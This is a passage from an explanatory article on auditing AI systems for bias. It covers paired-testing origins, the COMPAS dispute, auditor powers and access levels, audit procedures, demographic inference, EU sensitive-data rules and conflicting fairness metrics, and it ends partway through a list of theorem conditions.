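# AI Auditing and Socio-Technical Evaluation for Bias and Societal Harm

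## What an AI audit is and who carries one out

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation that operates it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone to account. The system may rank job applicants, estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, set a disabled person's care budget or pick the next video to show. The expectations may come from a statute, a technical standard, a company's own policy or the auditor's view of what is fair. Auditors look for many kinds of fault, including security holes, privacy breaches and products that do not work, but the practice grew out of research on discrimination and still tends to focus on it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gathered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022. Among those that tested a product, a model or an algorithm, about a third had some form of the word "bias" in the abstract, while only 14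 per cent mentioned accountability.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes accountability to require a body of people who can demand information from whoever acted, argue with them about the answer, and punish them. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which allowed twenty-five barons to question the king of England and use force if he offered no redress. An audit mostly provides the information that such a body can demand. Whether anyone can act on the findings depends on who did the audit and what powers they hold.

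People often use the word "audit" for benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates, which are better kept separate. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A score is not enough to hold anyone to account, but it becomes evidence in an audit once someone has set the score a particular system must reach. Birhane and colleagues draw much the same distinction, excluding papers that study fairness in the abstract and any testing by the engineers who built the system. An impact assessment is an organisation's forecast, written before launch, of whom the system could affect and how badly. An auditor may check that forecast, or find that nobody wrote one. A certificate attests that a product or a management process met a standard on a certain date, and passing an audit is one way to earn it. However, *Addressing the regulatory gap*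 (2024), a paper on EU rules, counts risk assessments, conformity assessments and certification as types of audit.

### From housing testers to algorithms

The basic technique is older than AI. When Black or Hispanic people reported that a landlord or agent had turned them away, fair housing groups in the United States could not tell whether the apartment had really been taken, so they sent a comparable white person to ask about it. If the agent offered it, the group had evidence for a court, as Yinger recounts in *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost*. Researchers then ran the same test on samples of homes, first in small studies in Southern California in 1955 and 1971, and then in a 1977 national study of 3,264 paired visits for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

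The comparison requires care. In the national study of 1989, which Yinger describes, the two testers in a pair were of the same sex and about the same age. Researchers gave them invented incomes and families that qualified both for the advertised home. The minority tester's income was slightly higher, so that money could not explain worse treatment. Both testers had the same training, visited within a short time of each other in random order, and filled in a long form without discussing their visits.

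A single paired test proves little, because an agent may treat two callers differently by chance. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract the share of tests in which the minority tester did better from the share in which the white tester did better. In HUD's 2012 study of 8,047 paired tests, agents rarely refused anyone an appointment, but they mentioned 17 per cent fewer homes to Black homebuyers than to white ones.

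Researchers cannot randomly assign a race to a human tester, and testers usually know what the study is about. Training cannot remove these problems, but written applications avoid them because a researcher can put any name on any CV. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, and the gap differed substantially between companies.

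Researchers began to turn these methods on software around 2010. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney compared the advertisements that Google displayed beside different names and found them 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black. Penn HCI's lecture slides, *AI Auditing*, list this result among the early milestones. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed a research programme of such audits. It cited as a warning SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents across the country used. SABRE's display favoured American's own flights, and the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this was the main reason for building it. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

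Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure of that sort would be enough for a modern platform, whose code is too complicated to interpret by reading and behaves differently with different data. They preferred to test the platform's output. An auditor could collect ordinary users' results, send automated queries, create fake accounts (known as sock puppets) or pay people to act as testers. They thought paying people was the most promising method, partly because a script posing as a user risked breaking the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a paid person doing the same searches probably did not. They also expected legal opposition that housing researchers had not faced. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among thousands of landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine examines a single company with lawyers who can contest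 it.

A 2016 audit of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, became the standard example of an AI audit. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used a public records request to get two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court records to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45 per cent) had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23 per cent). Among defendants who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

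In *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor Northpointe (later renamed Equivant) rejected the charge of bias. Its main objection was that ProPublica had ignored base rates, the share of each group that reoffends, and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own counts give this some support. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, while the overall base rates were 51 and 39 per cent respectively. On these figures, both sides' arithmetic was correct, but they disagreed about which number should count as a measure of bias.

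More academics took up auditing after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software. Auditing also became a business, and Birhane and colleagues found small consultancies such as ORCAA and BABL AI selling audits alongside Deloitte and Accenture. Some audits are now required by law. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms.

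### Who audits, and what they can compel

The organisation that builds or sells an AI system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. For COMPAS, the provider was Northpointe and the deployer was Broward County. An audit is internal if the provider or deployer carries it out itself, and external if an outsider does, whether the organisation hired the outsider or never wanted an audit. Birhane and colleagues instead call a hired firm internal, because it has a contract with the organisation it audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) follows an older scheme of first-, second- and third-party audits, which conventionally does not count the work of journalists, academics and non-profits as auditing. These labels matter less than what an auditor can obtain from an organisation that is unwilling to cooperate.

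A provider's own audit team can ask for any document, dataset or log, including before launch. It has no power over the managers who decide what happens next, and *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) warns of a conflict of interest when colleagues have to reveal each other's weaknesses. A hired firm sees what its contract allows. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the contract typically sets the scope of the audit and the level of engagement. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, engaged ORCAA and decided what the firm would examine.

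Regulators can have the strongest auditing powers, but only where a statute grants them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office examines documents, interviews staff and can impose fines; it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes influential guidance on AI risk but cannot require anyone to follow it. Even regulators with legal powers have to work out how to use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, found wide agreement that online safety would need regulatory inspections, but little agreement on what to inspect or how.

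Journalists can't force a company to release information, though they may be able to force a government to. ProPublica used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores from the sheriff, but those laws didn't cover Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company shared the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Academics often have less to work with. They test what a platform shows any visitor, or study open models and datasets, and may run a legal risk in doing so. One of Sandvig's co-authors was advised at the time that automated collection from websites was almost certainly illegal.

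Some campaigners litigate, and a court can compel disclosure and change. Birhane and colleagues cite the American Civil Liberties Union, which won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, forced the disclosure of secret contracts between companies and the UK government.

### What counts as bias, and as harm

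Part of the COMPAS dispute was over the word "bias", which has several meanings. In statistics, bias is systematic error, the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is biased in this sense, but it isn't unfair to any particular group. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice for or against someone. In law, the nearest idea is discrimination against a protected group, meaning people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race, age or disability.

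A system can easily be biased in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a firm has promoted men over equally good women for twenty years and trains a model on its records to predict promotions. The model may predict them very well, with no statistical bias, and most people would still call it biased. An auditor can measure a gap between groups, but to call that gap bias, the auditor must also judge what the system ought to have done.

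Harm is a similarly broad term. Researchers call it a harm of allocation when a system withholds a job, a loan, a benefit or release before trial. The housing tests, COMPAS and the Idaho case all concern this kind of harm. A harm of representation occurs when a system portrays a group in a harmful way. The advertisements in Sweeney's study associated Black-sounding names with criminality. They did not themselves deny anyone anything, but they might well have influenced an employer who looked up an applicant.

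Some harms affect society at large and are hard to trace to any one victim. Sandvig and colleagues describe how, in 2012, some YouTube uploaders drew viewers by marking videos with suggestive thumbnails as "responses" to popular topical clips. Any one viewer might have been content with the recommendation, but the researchers suggested that the pattern could breed misogyny and depress political participation when repeated across the site. Nobody had studied whether it did. Sending in a matched pair of testers would not answer that question, because the concern is what everyone sees rather than whether one user is treated better than another.

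### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law recognises two forms of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains as an employer intentionally treating people differently because of the group they belong to. For example, a warehouse operator might receive applications from 100 men and 100 women and use software to choose whom to interview. If a manager set the software to mark women down, that would be disparate treatment.

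Suppose instead that nobody mentions sex, but the software marks applicants down for any employment gap longer than a year. It picks 60 of the men and 36 of the women, because more of the women had taken time off to look after children. This is disparate impact, which Europeans call indirect discrimination. It occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's, and this figure is called the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The operator may still have a defence if the criterion measures something the job requires, but an unbroken work history would be hard to justify for a job packing boxes. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),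 regards this job-requirement test as the right one for CV-scoring software too.

Deleting applicants' sex from the data would not help the women here, because the employment gap would still act as a proxy for sex. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that software could also penalise women on one feature and favour them on another, so that equal numbers of men and women get interviews even though the two groups face different rules. Ferrara counts this as disparate treatment even if nobody intended it, which is a looser use of the term than in law.

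Most bias audits rely on the theory of disparate impact, because a table of outcomes doesn't reveal intent, but the US federal government has turned against the theory. The Supreme Court first recognised it in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*. On 9 June 2026 the Department of Justice went further and issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional to the extent that they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local law, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*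 (2026). Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green list New York, New Jersey, Illinois and California among the states that recognise such claims.

Suppose the warehouse operator hires an auditor, who reports the ratio of 0.6, and a local law requires the operator to publish it. The operator may ignore the law. It may publish the figure and keep interviewing 36 women for every 60 men. Or it may drop the rule on employment gaps and interview more women, but hire no more of them than before. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether audits lead to compliance and whether compliance reduces harm.

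## How an audit is carried out and what the auditor can see

An impact ratio of 0.6 may be unreliable because the auditor counted the wrong outcome, tested an old version of the software or guessed applicants' sex from their first names. To make such mistakes less likely, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a five-stage procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed from industries with long experience of checking dangerous products, such as aviation and medical devices. They call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in contrast to most AI development.

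Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. The same stages would suit a tool that ranks CVs. Suppose a software company has built one to sell to employers, including the warehouse operator, and the software company's internal audit team must check it before launch.

### Five stages, from scoping to reflection

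Auditors begin with scoping, or deciding what to examine. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the company's principles, such as avoiding unfair discrimination. The auditors ask who will use the software, whom it could hurt and what happened when others launched something similar, but they hardly use the software itself at this stage. Then they write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which lists the likely harms and their severity. For the CV tool, they might note that a recruiter with 300 applicants will read only the top 20, so a slightly lower score can keep someone from getting an interview.

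Scoping can fail because company principles are vague. An auditor can't tell from the word "fairness" which differences between groups matter. Engineers also find it hard to spot their own assumptions. For example, a team whose members have all had unbroken careers may not think to ask about employment gaps. Raji and colleagues therefore want outside experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review.

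In the second stage, mapping, the auditors find out how the product works and who made which decisions. They read the records of earlier versions and interview the staff, then produce a list of the people involved, a diagram of the system and a report on the interviews. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and ranking them for testing. The CV tool might contain one model that extracts dates and job titles from a document and another that scores them against the job description. If the first misreads foreign CV formats, the second could score migrants lowest even if it applies the same criteria to everyone. Mapping is meant to catch faults like this, which arise when each team makes a sensible choice but nobody checks how the choices combine. It fails when the auditors can't reach the people who know how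 the system was built.

In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that the product team should have written during development. Two especially useful ones are the datasheet, which describes a dataset, including how it was collected and which people are in it, and the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. The datasheet for the CV tool might reveal that the training data came from a single haulage firm that had hired mostly men.

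The documents are often scattered across teams or do not exist, because AI developers revise their products quickly and rarely write down requirements first. The auditors can make the team write the missing documents, or write them themselves, but a datasheet written two years late depends on people's memories. Staff may also tick the boxes on the checklist without thinking, so Raji and colleagues suggest avoiding yes-or-no questions and asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk.

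The auditors do not work intensively with the software until the fourth stage, testing. They start with the failures they ranked highest during mapping. For the CV tool, they could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name or in a two-year career break. They could then try combinations, such as a woman over 50 with a foreign degree, in case the tool treats her worse than her sex, age or degree alone would predict. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that combines how likely each failure is with how much damage it would do. Tests vary greatly between products, so a team can easily miss a failure it did not imagine. Employers may also use the tool in ways its designers did not expect, such as ranking people for promotion, and a test before launch will miss that unless somebody foresaw it.

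In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix what they can. They put all the documents into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry that lets a later reader reconstruct each decision, and summarise it in a final report. Management can then launch the product, change it or drop it. In the paper's examples, the photo booth could go ahead after engineers retrain it on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off by default, while the company might cancel the child abuse tool.

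Audits usually have no pass mark at this stage. If the CV tool selects women at 0.85 times the rate of men, somebody has to decide whether that is good enough. Raji and colleagues leave this open and hope that ethics will one day have agreed thresholds, as safety engineering does. They also acknowledge that internal audits involve a conflict of interest and could become a way of managing the company's reputation. Because their two clients are fictional, their paper can show what documents an audit would produce but not whether a real company would act on them.

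### The assurance audit

An employer thinking of buying the CV tool has little reason to trust a report by the seller's own staff. Investors have the same problem with company accounts, so they rely on outside accountants, who check the figures against a published standard and give an opinion. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt this model to AI in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, calling it a "criterion audit". They all worked for the audit firm BABL AI, so they had practical experience and a commercial interest.

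Under their framework, an independent auditor decides whether a system meets every criterion on a fixed, public list taken from a law or a standard. Each criterion has to be specific enough for the auditor to say plainly whether the evidence satisfies it. An assurance audit of this kind therefore ends with a definite answer, whereas Raji and colleagues' auditors ask what could go wrong, a question with no definite end.

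The auditor first learns about the system through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a provisional view. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading the original message logs or watching an employee repeat a calculation. The company may correct factual errors before the report is published. The report states which criteria the system met, the overall result and the auditor's formal opinion. The company then receives a certificate that records a pass or a fail.

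Lam and colleagues recommend that the company run the bias tests and the auditor only verify them. They argue that this is cheaper for a firm with hundreds of algorithms, and that auditors who do their own testing would have to judge the quality of their own work. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The arrangement suits accounting, where companies have long kept books in a standard form. It is riskier for AI because the company chooses the dataset and the outcome to count, and the auditor has to notice when those choices favor the company.

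Many of their criteria are designed to expose those choices. They wrote the criteria for New York City's hiring law, which requires only impact ratios, and added requirements on governance and risk assessment. The seller of the CV tool would have to justify its definition of a favourable outcome, since a tool may look fair if the outcome is an interview but unfair if it is a job offer. The seller would also have to disclose every setting an employer can change, say which settings it used in the test, and explain any impact ratio below 0.8. Finally, it would have to name a person or committee with responsibility for bias and enough influence to get the product changed.

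Lam and colleagues expect auditors to use what they learn in one part of an audit when they check another. For example, if the company's risk assessment mentions that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking the impact ratios should ask whether those ratios account for who appears on that page.

The main weakness of an assurance audit is that it depends on the criteria. If no criterion covers foreign CV formats and the company's risk assessment omits them, the tool could pass even if it ranks migrants last. The auditor's opinion may also be hard to interpret. Financial auditors choose between four types of opinion with settled meanings, including a disclaimer, in which the auditor explains why they cannot give an opinion. Lam and colleagues found no widely used equivalent in AI auditing, so buyers cannot easily tell how much to trust a "pass".

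### Levels of access

Both procedures require the company's full cooperation, which many auditors cannot count on. The table lists the main levels of access to the CV tool. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public scraping | Collect job adverts, marketing claims and any results visible to the public | The scores, and the applicants whom the tool ranked low |
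| Simulated users | Send employers fictitious applications and count the replies | Whether the software or a recruiter made the decision |
| Query access | Submit any CV and read its score | The reasons for the score, and what happens to real applicants |
| Internal logs | Compare results for real applicants over months or years | Any step or person that the system did not record |
| Model weights | Examine how the model arrives at a score | Where the training data came from, and how employers use the scores |
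| Documents and staff | Learn why the developers made their choices | Whether the software behaves as people say it does |

These levels do not form a strict ranking, because an auditor who had every document but could not run the software would know less about its behaviour than someone who could only submit CVs. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give evidence about the particular system under audit, however it was built, and let the auditor test cases that have not yet come up in practice. They are also much quicker than the paired housing tests, since a script can submit 10,000 pairs of CVs in an afternoon.

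### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) agree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries are useful, but think auditors should often have more access. They call query access "black-box", access to the weights and other internals "white-box", and access to documents, data and information about development and use "outside-the-box".

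They first argue that no auditor can try every input. An auditor has to guess which CVs might cause trouble, and may never think to test the one phrase that gets an applicant rejected. The auditor also cannot study the components separately. If the CV tool has a filter that rejects some applicants before the ranking model sees them, an auditor who can see only final scores may blame the wrong part. Equal selection rates can also hide biased reasoning, as in Ferrara's example of offsetting penalties. When a query does find a fault, it rarely reveals the cause. Developers can retrain the model on the failed examples, but this may not fix the underlying problem.

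With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, instead of guessing. This access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political opinions. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the chatbot did not flatter the user. An auditor with access to the model's internals can train a separate classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity, whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter one side.

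An auditor could look for information about an applicant's sex in the CV tool in the same way. Finding none would be reassuring, though a better classifier might still detect it. If the classifier did find it, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and still under development.

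An auditor can see from the results of a company's internal tests where others have already looked. With access to the training data, the auditor may also be able to find where a bias came from. Records of the developers' decisions make it easier to hold the developers responsible.

Casper and colleagues make a good case that access affects what an audit can find, and that auditors should always report how much access they had. Their argument for access to weights is less compelling for bias audits than for safety tests, because it draws on a survey of earlier research in which many of the examples involve inputs designed to make an image or language model fail, or harmful abilities that reappear after further training. An auditor doesn't need an elaborate attack to discover that the CV tool gives women lower scores. Logs and an honest account of the training data would probably help more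 than the weights. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found several disparities in five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, although the vendor of its search platform kept the ranking logic secret from both the auditor and the agency.

A company may behave differently towards an auditor it recognises, and logs also help to detect this. The auditor can resubmit a sample of past applicants' CVs to the same version of the tool and check that the scores match those in the logs. Because the company also supplies the logs, the auditor should extract the sample personally or watch someone do it.

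### Companies' objections and possible compromises

Companies have several reasons to refuse deeper access. The weights and training method may be trade secrets that would help competitors if leaked, and people could misuse a stolen model. Applicants who knew the CV tool's formula could fill their CVs with whatever raises their scores. Logs raise a privacy problem because they contain the addresses and work histories of job applicants who did not agree to take part in an audit.

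Some companies have denied that deeper access is useful. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also point out that companies have a self-interested reason to resist, since a thorough audit could reveal poor performance or careless management and expose them to lawsuits.

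Their paper describes three types of safeguard. The technical one lets auditors run their analyses remotely on the company's servers, through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. In one variant, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data from the company, which then runs the tests on the real system and returns the results. This would also protect applicants' privacy, because the auditor need not see any real CVs. Such an interface is difficult to design well, because some combinations of outputs would let a skilled auditor reconstruct the weights, and blocking all of them might block legitimate tests too. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

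One physical safeguard is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar, employing more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear facilities on site. Working on site gives auditors more freedom than a remote interface, but it requires travel and staff time.

The third safeguard is legal. Financial auditors see highly sensitive information under confidentiality clauses and detailed terms of engagement, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues believe that under comparable rules, AI auditors would be no more likely to leak secrets than a company's own employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit.

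These measures address much of the objection about secrecy, but they give companies no reason to grant auditors more access. As of early 2024, the outside audits of leading AI systems that Casper and colleagues knew of had relied on queries and some limited documentation. Legislatures can require companies to provide more, as the EU has done for researchers who want data from the largest online platforms.

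### Finding out who belongs to which group

Even an auditor with complete logs may be unable to calculate an impact ratio, because the logs often do not record applicants' race, disability or even sex. Tests with invented CVs avoid this problem, but they show only whether the tool reacts to a name. They do not measure disparate impact, which concerns how many real women or Black applicants the tool turned away.

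Self-reported demographic data is usually the most accurate, but many applicants don't provide it, perhaps because they fear that an employer will use it against them. In the Barcelona records, 24 per cent of entries did not list a gender and 14.5 per cent did not list a country of origin. If people who decline to answer have different prospects from those who answer, a ratio calculated only from those who answer will be misleading. The New York audits are also missing demographic data, and Lam and colleagues' criteria require a company to disclose how many applicants are in the unknown group.

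The auditor can instead infer sex from a first name, and ethnicity from a surname and an address. A common method for ethnicity starts with census figures on the ethnicity of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for the neighbourhood. Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The method then gives odds of three to one, or a 75 per cent chance, that the applicant is Black. It assumes that, within each ethnic group, surname is unrelated to where people live, which is only roughly true.

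Errors in these guesses can hide discrimination. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the CV tool selects 400 white and 300 Black applicants. The true impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose also that the auditor's method misclassifies a random fifth of each group. The "white" group then contains 800 white and 200 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 320 and 60. The "Black" group contains 800 Black and 200 white applicants, of whom it selected 240 and 80. The measured selection rates are 38 and 32 per cent, so the ratio is 0.84 and the tool passes.

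Random errors make groups look more alike, but errors are seldom random. The method is most likely to mistake a Black applicant for a white one when the applicant lives in a mostly white area, and such applicants may have better-paid jobs and stronger CVs. Suppose it misclassifies 200 Black applicants in this way, 100 of whom the tool selected, and makes no other errors. The selection rate for the remaining "Black" group is 200 out of 800, or 25 per cent. For the enlarged "white" group it is 500 out of 1,200, or about 42 per cent. The ratio of the two rates falls from its true value of 0.75 to 0.60, which makes the gap between the groups look larger than it is.

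An auditor who knows the size of these errors can correct for them. One way to measure them is to compare the guesses with the answers of applicants who stated their ethnicity. Lam and colleagues require a company that uses inference to disclose and justify its method, and to carry the resulting error through to the published ratios. Official guidance on the New York law forbids inference, though the regulators indicated to Lam and colleagues that it might be acceptable for specially collected test data.

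### Sensitive data under EU law

In the EU, a company that wants to ask applicants about their ethnicity also needs legal permission to use the answers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an auditor can check for bias against women or older people without this particular permission.

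The AI Act's original exception for bias testing covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that deployers can introduce bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk list can also do harm, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits. The seller of the CV tool could already use ethnicity data to look for bias, and the warehouse operator now can too.

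Six conditions apply to everyone who relies on the exception:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people can see it, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
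- The company deletes it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

The use must also be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. For the companies that the amendment added, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for such limits. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that they wanted the exception to apply only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious", a phrase that does not appear in the article.

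The exception is already available, and the AI Act's main duties for hiring systems don't begin until 2 December 2027, so providers have time to look for bias before the law requires it. The article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers of those systems or for everyone else the amendment added. A warehouse operator that does not want to know its impact ratio by ethnicity can therefore choose not to collect the data.

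The ban on access by other parties could complicate external audits. The article does not mention auditors, but read literally, it would stop a company from giving its applicants' ethnicity records to an outside firm. The auditor might have to write the analysis and let the company's staff run it, as in Casper and colleagues' proposal for mock data, and then find a way to check that they ran it honestly.

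## Measuring unequal outcomes between groups

An auditor who knows each applicant's group and what the CV tool did with each application can compare the groups in several ways. Two of these comparisons may lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues identify at least six kinds of fairness for tools that score defendants, and describe trade-offs among them and between fairness and accuracy.

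### The measures and the complaints behind them

Most of the measures start from four counts for each group. True positives (TP) are qualified applicants the tool selected, and false positives (FP) are unqualified applicants it selected. False negatives (FN) are qualified applicants it rejected, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified applicants it rejected. "Qualified" stands for whatever the tool tries to predict, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan.

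| Measure | Formula | Complaint it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants in the group | Few people in this group get through |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group | Another group gets through more often |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates, so every impact ratio is 1 | The groups do not get equal shares of the opportunity |
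| Equal true-positive rates (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) is the same in each group | Qualified people in one group miss out more often |
| Equal false-positive rates (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) is the same in each group | Unqualified people in one group get through more often |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP), the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in each group | Selection is a less reliable sign of quality in one group |
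| Calibration | At every score, the same share of each group is qualified | The same score means different things for different groups |

A false positive benefits a job applicant but harms a defendant whom a tool wrongly labels as dangerous. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned error rates, while Northpointe defended the scores by citing predictive parity.

The measures also need different data. Anyone with a list of applicants and outcomes can calculate selection rates. The other measures require the auditor to know who was qualified, and an employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that developers often have more of this information while building and validating a model than a court has afterwards. Raghavan and Kim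 want regulators to use it.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose most of the selected applicants in one group scored 90 and most of those in the other scored 60. A larger share of the selected applicants in the higher-scoring group will turn out to be qualified, even if a given score indicates the same chance of being qualified in both groups.

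*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that calibration does not rule out discrimination either. If a fifth of a group's applicants are qualified, a tool could ignore their CVs and give each of them a 20 per cent chance of being qualified. That figure is correct for the group as a whole, but the best applicants score no higher than the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply through the CV tool, and 500 applicants from group A and 200 from group B are qualified. The tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group.

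| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but selected | 50 | 80 |
| Total selected | 450 | 240 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 67% |

The tool selects qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and it also selects unqualified applicants at the same rate in both. But the impact ratio is 240/450, or 0.53, far below four-fifths. The tool also fails predictive parity, because a third of the people it selects from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth of those it selects from group A. A manager who notices this may start to distrust all of the tool's recommendations from group B, including the 160 people who are qualified.

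### Why the tests conflict

Retraining the tool will not remove this conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified, and let n be the number of applicants in the group. The tool selects TPR × p × n qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × n unqualified people. Dividing the unqualified by the qualified gives

(1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

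and rearranging this gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The right-hand side is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 for group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 for group B.

The term p / (1 − p) depends on who applied, and it is four times as large for group A. If the two groups had the same PPV and TPR, group A's false-positive rate would therefore have to be four times group B's. To raise group B's PPV to 89 per cent while still selecting 160 qualified people, the tool could select only 20 of the 800 unqualified ones, or 2.5 per cent. The total selected from group B would then fall to 180 and the impact ratio to 0.40. Demographic parity would instead lower group B's PPV, because the tool would have to select 450 people from that group, at least 250 of them unqualified.

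When base rates differ between groups, a useful tool can satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates only if it never selects anyone unqualified, which makes the false-positive rate zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

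- Scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

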